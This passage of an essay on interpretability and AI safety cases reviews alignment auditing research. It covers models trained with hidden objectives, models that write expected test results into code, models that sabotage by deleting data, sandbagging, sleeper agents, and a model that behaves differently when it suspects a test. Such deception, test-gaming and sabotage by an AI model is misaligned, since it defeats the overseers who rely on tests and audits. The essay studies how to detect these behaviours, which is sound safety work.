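Knowing the model's objective is more useful than having a list of its habits, because someone who also knows the contents of the invented paper can then predict that the model will act on the five biases left out of the second step. The list alone gives no reason to expect this. The prediction held in the replication, where a Llama model with similar training also acted on five biases that the researchers had held back.

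The winning teams could therefore answer some new what-if questions and apply their explanation to new cases, which are two parts of the four-part test, but only for the model's behaviour. Someone who knows only the objective can't say which components carry it out or what would happen if one were switched off.

The objective can also be stated in one sentence: the model does what it believes reward models will score highly. Once a team had found this, every member could understand it, including those who hadn't helped find it. So a group can divide the work of an audit and still end up with an explanation that each member understands. That would be much harder if the flaw took thousands of labels to describe.

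### Labels that lead back to the training data

According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the teams found the objective partly by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. However, that autoencoder had learned its features from data that included the invented documents. Later tests suggest that this was crucial, because auditing agents could win the game with such an autoencoder but failed with one trained without the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that autoencoders may work in this game as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

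An investigator who finds the documents still has to connect them to the model's habits, but the documents already contain most of the explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that real training data may contain very few examples of a flaw, or none that are specifically responsible for it. In that case, labels that help people search the data would be little use.

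The replication shows that a label can mislead without the documents. The researchers used a standard autoencoder to find a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population, wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama model, the same feature had responded mainly to scientific and technical text, such as chemistry terms. An investigator with a label based on the original model would have had to notice that it no longer fitted and replace it. Correcting such errors is the third part of the four-part test. But the researchers already knew the objective when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

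Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about hindsight in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Investigators in their game had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models these were. The results were promising, but the researchers don't regard them as strong evidence that autoencoders would have let investigators identify the models during the game.

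### Agents play the same game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start over as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Marks and colleagues' game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

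The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single runs. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

If each run succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs would find the objective is

$$1 - 0.87^n,$$

which is 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. Real runs probably aren't independent, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. And ten reports with one right answer among them are of little use until someone recognises which one is right. Without a step that compares the findings, the runs would resemble Delarivière's Composite Class, whose members each add their own answers to the exam paper.

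These success rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers also used the game to develop the agents. The agents sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. Even so, a person who reads a winning agent's report can test its conclusion on the model and understand the objective as well as the human teams did.

Bricken and colleagues also built two agents for other parts of an audit. One receives a description of a behaviour and designs a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent looks for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of the ten that the researchers had planted, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review.

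### Fifty-six models with one secret each

A single game cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some write the expected test results into programs and present the programs as real solutions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

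An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do besides chat with the model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have a helper model write many texts for the target model to continue | 58.0% |
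| Have a helper model set up many conversations in which the target model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Have a helper model write many openings for the target model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Use these three methods, one at a time, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read another agent's test conversations with the target model | 30.9% |
| Compare normal answers with answers after steering the target model towards honesty | 22.3% |

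None of the three best tools uses the internals of the target model. Tools that read or change its activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training not to admit it. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did little to raise average success in any group of models.

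In a few cases, though, feature labels helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had the autoencoder, whose labels mentioned AI governance and regulation. Other tools worked better, with up to 15 successful runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool. It never had the model continue a text in two thirds of the runs where it could. Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported flaws they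 didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Even a useful label wasn't always enough. For one of the models that cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent had this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Toon's Tom is in a similar position when he has an aeronautics course on his computer but can't explain Dutch roll. Each of them, together with the tool, has the information but can't yet use it to answer questions.

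The scoring was also generous, because an agent could make ten guesses and succeed if one was right. Such an agent hasn't identified which behaviour the model has, so it can't reliably predict what the model will do. The agent also started with the information that every model had a planted behaviour. If only five models in 100 had one, the agent would find about three of them with its best tool, but it would make 1,000 guesses across the 100 models, and somebody would have to pick out the correct ones.

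### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. One is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that these models match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. Activation oracles were also among the most useful interpretability tools on AuditBench.

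*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) notes that current oracles don't provide the confidence estimate an auditor needs to know when to believe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by ten percentage points, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made things up.

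Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description, don't need to be given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the model that tries to score well with reward models. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the investigating agent because it had no information about the 2025 game and so couldn't recite the answer. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoders found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with only other tools.

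In a typical success with the new tool, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description that linked this to known biases of reward models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder identified a feature for chocolate in recipes but not what connected it to the other habits. The new tool mainly helped agents understand what the habits had in common, and didn't help them find significantly more habits.

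Searching the training data was still easier when the agent knew where to look. Agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they concentrated on the later stages of training, where they expected the flaw to originate.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these descriptions may not explain anything. They imagine an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the description would score just as well if it claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class. The score shows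 that a description picks out the right activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does. Researchers need to change the activation to find that out.

In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6. The model was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A reader of the description could therefore have answered a what-if question about the model's internals, though not reliably.

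Šekrst and Geld's more serious objection is that investigators most need these tools for hidden goals and deception, where a production model provides no answer to check against. This is a real problem for claims about what a model believes or wants, but less so for flaws whose cause people can trace. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one such message, the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions eventually led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

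Nobody had planted this flaw. The researchers could explain its cause, test a what-if question about it and identify the data that needed correcting, all without knowing which circuit chose the language.

### One auditor and 2,100 transcripts

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a person and an agent together in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it, and added two models without sabotage training. An agent then tested all five models in about 2,100 conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

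Bowman classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left this out. The averages didn't reveal it either, probably because all five models behaved badly in many other ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

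The agent therefore had the evidence it needed, in thousands of separate pieces, but didn't put it together. A team of people can fail in the same way if each member reports a problem accurately but nobody reads all the reports. In this audit, one person, Bowman, put the evidence together and could then describe what the models did and give examples, mostly from coding tasks. Bowman still couldn't have said which features or components produced the sabotage, but didn't need to know this to conclude that Anthropic shouldn't release the saboteurs widely.

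### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may develop more diffusely. A tool's success in an auditing game also depends partly on how the researchers planted the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models trained to have quirks about cakes, Italian food or military submarines. The quirks were equally strong but came from different training methods, and an activation oracle could read some of the models much better than others.

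*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test that used behaviours nobody had planted. An agent looked for the causes of a behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour appeared in 30 responses to each version. Other agents then tried to predict those measurements. Each prediction answers a new what-if question, so this task comes closer to the first part of the four-part test than naming a hidden flaw does.

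Anthropic reports in a summary of the work that agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the conversation. Training models on the results of such experiments worked better. The models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, even in settings that their training hadn't covered. A model can thus get better at answering what-if questions about itself even if no one, including the people who trained it, can explain why its answers are right.

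## Whether spread-out understanding can support a safety judgement

One bad finding can be enough to stop a model's release, and Bowman needed only a few damning conversations to reject a saboteur. Approving a model takes more, because the approval also covers things the model might do that nobody has seen yet. A safety judgement is a decision that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and someone is accountable for that decision. People can set out their reasons for it in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and some AI developers have begun to write them too.

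### Where an explanation enters a safety case

Suppose the hospital manager has to decide whether patients may use the invented chatbot on the hospital's website. The case for letting them depends on three claims:

1. In tests, the chatbot refused almost all patients' questions about doses.
2. It will also refuse when patients phrase these questions in ways that nobody tested.
3. If it does give a dose, patients will check with a pharmacist before they take anything.

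Transcripts can support the claim about tests, and a survey of patients could support the claim about pharmacists. The circuit report matters for the untested phrasings because an account of what causes a refusal also applies to messages nobody has tried. Here it counts against approval, since Ruth found that any patient who mentions a nurse may get an answer.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer of advanced AI could make: the model can't cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or other AI systems that people have reason to trust judge it safe. Interpretability bears mainly on the third. Ordinary tests can't show that a model would behave well if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

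Anthropic faced this problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks. During tests, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. Researchers found internal representations connected with this suspicion, suppressed them and repeated some of the tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to undermine its overall conclusions.

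This evidence supported the claim that the test results were still informative, though it did not show that the model was safe. Nobody needed a full account of how the model recognises a test to rely on the results, but the researchers did need some reason to think they had suppressed enough of that recognition.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could object that machine-made explanations have no place in a safety case, even when they are accurate:

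1. An explanation supports a safety judgement only if someone who answers for the judgement understands the mechanism it describes.
2. When an automated pipeline produces the explanation, no individual understands the mechanism.
3. Understanding that belongs to a group, or to people together with their tools, does not reach the person who answers.

Therefore the explanation does not support the judgement.

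The argument rests on what we expect of someone who signs off on a decision. If the chatbot harms a patient, an inquiry will question the hospital manager, and "the database had good scores" would be a poor answer. Groups also act through their members, as Lackey pointed out, so a person has to make the decision even if the understanding is spread across a team.

### Relying on a good record

A safety judgement may not require anyone to understand the mechanism. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that progress on safety doesn't depend on such understanding. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule, and the essay recommends that AI researchers similarly study and control broad patterns of activity instead of individual neurons and circuits. It also gives a reason to distrust any explanation short enough for a manager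 to read. A large model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so the paragraph will probably leave out the unusual cases in which risks often arise.

People can use a model's internals without understanding them. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests miss. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a detector could recognise this behaviour from the models' activations. Someone could rely on such a detector because it had caught known cases, even if they couldn't explain how the deception works.

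But a record can't show failures that haven't yet had a chance to happen. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in ten million. A test of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure, while a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten failures a day. Hilton (2025) adds in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more likely when conditions change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and an ordinary sample of conversations from 2026 would never include that case.

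A good record can therefore replace understanding if the tests resemble real use and would reveal any failure too harmful to discover later. Researchers disagree about how often this will be true. According to Barez and colleagues, better training may eventually make mechanistic understanding unnecessary for safety, but for now researchers will probably need it to diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

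### Explanations that only a program has to follow

Another way round the sceptic's demand is to have a program check the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, in which a verifier program uses a network's weights and an explanation of it to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its performance. A better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Running a model on all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, would prove its accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible for larger models.

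The researchers therefore analysed one model by hand. Its single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each step up in the numbers multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The researchers confirmed that the other models worked the same way, and used the explanation to write programs that didn't have to check every input separately.

Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a program $C$ never overstates a model's accuracy:

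$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ of this design.}$$

The other is a record of running $C$ on the model in question. Nobody has to trust the explanation that inspired $C$, because a mistake in the explanation can lower the guarantee but can't make it false.

| What the proof does | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
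| Splits the model into its main paths and checks each one | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the explanation of what the paths do | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guaranteed less because the explanation was incomplete, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by one point in either direction. If they vary independently, the total shift will typically be about three points, but the proof has to allow for ten. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of these worst-case errors as a key obstacle, since it can quickly reduce the guarantee to nothing.

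*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs still work only on small models, and that the same is true of a method by Hadad and colleagues, which finds circuits and proves that they match the network over a whole range of inputs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build a compact proof from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Part of the error in such a proof comes from neurons that serve several features.

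### Estimates without a human reader

The Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment organisation, settles for estimates instead of proofs in the hope of explaining much larger networks. In its *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

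Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability with about three million samples, but finding the catastrophe by trial would take about $10^{18}$.

ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation with which an algorithm can do at least as well as sampling in the same time. Let $M(c, x)$ be the network's output for input $x$ in context $c$, and let sampling use $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The algorithm's estimate $G(c)$ must then satisfy

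$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)])^2\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

The left side is the estimate's average squared error, and the right side is the error that sampling would achieve. ARC included the context because, without it, an explanation could consist only of the network's average output. With a random context, the explanation has to help with questions whose answers nobody wrote into it. The four-part test requires the same of a person.

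ARC's algorithm must also base its conclusions on the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. The algorithm is not allowed to assume that the untested inputs are similar without a structural reason. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only in tests.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of one kind of network without running any inputs. Their method calculates the means, variances and similar statistics of the activations layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

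However, these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve such methods, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper and that trained networks are a much harder goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and passing it to the algorithm.

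Critics also doubt that the search would find the right structure. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that the search would have to explain any scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, even though scheming does not affect the model's performance in training. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

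These programmes weaken the sceptic's claim that an explanation is useless unless a person understands it. In compact proofs, explanations have already been useful in a way that doesn't depend on a person understanding them, though only for tiny models. But someone still has to understand what a guarantee covers. "Gives no dangerous advice" has no exact definition, unlike "outputs the largest of four numbers", and the hospital manager can't rely on a program to judge whether a formal substitute is close enough.

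### Understanding the part that matters

No individual understands ten million features, but few decisions require anyone to. The manager needs to know that mentioning a nurse weakens refusals, which Ruth could explain in five minutes. The hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' auditing game could also be stated in one sentence. So someone may understand the relevant mechanism even when a pipeline has produced far more labels than anyone can read.

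The harder problem is to know which part is relevant. Teams usually pick out features by their labels, so a wrong label can remove a feature from consideration. Suppose a pipeline labels ten million features, and experts check 300 random labels without finding an error. If a share $p$ of all labels is wrong, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

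The experts can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still leave up to about 100,000 wrong labels out of ten million.

If the experts instead checked 5 per cent of the labels, the share that Barez and colleagues give as an example, they would have to read 500,000. If they found no errors, the limit would fall to about 60 wrong labels. At five minutes a label, however, the review would take more than 40,000 hours.

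A low error rate is also weak evidence that the most important labels are correct. If ten of the ten million features are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including any of them. Checking every label that mentions deception as well would still miss a dangerous feature whose label sounds harmless. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that makes this mistake. It examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds no cause for concern and concludes that the model is safer.

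### Ruling out a mechanism

Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding it and testing it with an intervention. Showing that no dangerous mechanism exists is much harder, because the claim covers every part of the network and every way the parts could work together.

In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, researchers report that they found no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. Suppose the researchers had thought it equally likely that such a circuit did or did not exist, and that it could be anywhere. Even if their search would certainly have found a circuit in the part they examined, the probability that one exists falls only from 50 per cent to

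$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%.$$

Searching a replacement model provides even weaker evidence, because the original may contain mechanisms that the replacement lacks. Removing a circuit also does not prove that the behaviour has gone, because other components may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 Small.

Careful explanations by people can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn operations on mathematical groups. The next year, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account. If three teams needed several years to explain toy networks, a clean report on a large model should not count for much by itself.

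Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers say exactly where they looked. They could report, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. A safety case can use that claim if other evidence covers the rest of the network. A guarantee about a model's outputs on all inputs would rule out the bad behaviour without listing the mechanisms, which is one reason to want compact proofs or ARC's estimates for large models.

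### How understanding reaches the person who answers

Even if Anna, Jakob and Helen understand the circuit together, the hospital manager may not. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla describe a general form of this problem in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014). When many people share the work of a project, each makes judgements that partly reflect their own interests and values, and there may be nobody who can vouch for the whole result. They argue that accountability requires a model of the collaboration itself, including how these interests and values affect the work.

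Anna, for example, may have chosen a small autoencoder to save money. Jakob may have deleted weak connections so that people could read the graph, and Helen may have left an odd result out of the report because of a deadline. Each choice could be reasonable, yet together they might hide what the network does when a patient mentions a nurse in Portuguese. An experiment log wouldn't reveal this unless it also recorded why the three made those choices.

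Scattered safety knowledge had fatal consequences with the Boeing 737 MAX. A function called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and aviation authorities in other countries, then examined how the FAA had certified the flight control system.

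The team reported in October 2019 that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and unified function in the certification documents. Information about it was fragmented and spread across disconnected groups, so people had trouble recognising its implications. Boeing had also failed to update its descriptions of MCAS in those documents as the design changed. Many people had some of the relevant knowledge, and much of it was recorded, but the process didn't bring it together for those who had to judge the aircraft.

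The sceptic can cite this as evidence that understanding often fails to reach the person who answers, but it doesn't show that understanding never can. The review recommended assessing aircraft systems as an integrated whole. For the chatbot, the hospital could make one person responsible for assembling the full explanation and require a record of the evidence each claim depends on. A reviewer from outside the team could then try to refute the explanation. The manager should also be able to ask about cases the report doesn't cover and get reasons as well as an answer. A manager who can follow those reasons and use them to question the next claim has begun to understand the mechanism.

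The reviewer is important because a good explanation of a wrong answer can be persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to check it, much like a manager reading a circuit report. The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

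| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | About 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | About 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | About 47% |

Arguments for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. People accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones only when they saw arguments on both sides. The groups were small, and participants judged answers rather than explanations of networks, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a safety case should include the best argument against approval, preferably from someone who didn't write the argument for it.

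### Correcting a model without seeing inside it

Some researchers want to give people in the manager's position more control without requiring them to learn how networks work. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question and correct a model in their own terms. The paper presents a research agenda rather than a finished system.

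In one example, a doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, then asks what the model considered. An investigator model reads the medical model's activations and reports that one factor was the patient's hair colour. When the doctor objects, an agent permanently changes the medical model's weights so that the investigator no longer detects any influence from hair colour. The investigator then examines further cases to confirm the correction worked.

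The doctor knows that hair colour is irrelevant to surgery, and that is the part that matters. Barez would also judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, which is a much better standard than whether they convince anyone. But in this example the same investigator guides the correction and checks it, so the change might stop the investigator from detecting hair colour without stopping the medical model from using it. A more independent check would be to give the model pairs of patient records that differ only in hair colour and see whether its advice changes.

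Another of Barez's examples shows why a permanent correction needs care. A patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and feels out of breath. The model diagnoses a lung infection, but Barez treats jet lag as more likely. Long flights also increase the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which can cause the same symptoms and can be fatal. A permanent correction in favour of jet lag could therefore endanger later patients, even if it did exactly what the doctor asked.

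The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives specialists a larger role. It proposes five guardrails for automated interpretability:

1. Experts review a random sample of explanations without knowing which ones have already passed or failed automatic checks.
2. The pipeline explains features several times, for example with different explainer models, and sends inconsistent explanations for review. It also tests some explanations by intervention.
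3. Auditors construct features that are meant to fool the pipeline, and find out whether they do.
4. The pipeline reports its confidence and its estimated error rate, partly from features that people have already explained.
5. Regulators treat unchecked explanations as hypotheses, and re-evaluate earlier analyses when the pipeline improves or developers fine-tune the model.

The two proposals catch different mistakes. A doctor may notice that the model relies on an assumption that is wrong for a particular patient, which an interpretability expert would probably miss. The expert is more likely to notice when an explanation sounds medically sensible but doesn't match what the network does. A hospital would need both kinds of check.

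But combining them would be difficult because every correction by a doctor changes the model. If 20 doctors each made one permanent correction a day to a shared model, regulators who followed the survey's advice might have to reconsider earlier analyses 20 times a day. The hospital could collect the corrections, test them together and release a new version every few months. The doctors would then have to wait for their corrections to take effect, but someone could take responsibility for each version.

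### When each side is right

The sceptic's argument holds when a safety case depends on a dangerous mechanism being absent, nobody can say how much of the network was searched, and the failure would be too rare or too harmful to learn about from experience. More labels would not fix such a case, and a larger team would fix it only if the person making the safety judgement could question its members and get reasons that an independent reviewer had tried to refute.

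The argument fails for narrower claims when somebody understands the mechanism the claim depends on and can explain it to the person responsible for the judgement. The evidence should also include checks that don't share the explainer model's mistakes, such as interventions or tests with real users. A formal guarantee could remove the need to understand the mechanism, if the person responsible knows what the guarantee covers. If thorough tests would reveal every failure that matters, the judgement may not need an explanation.

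The hospital manager might therefore approve the chatbot for pharmacists, who know the usual doses and would notice a wrong one. Ruth's finding is a good reason not to approve it for patients. Correcting the nurse feature would remove that reason, but the manager would still need evidence about what else can bypass the chatbot's refusals.
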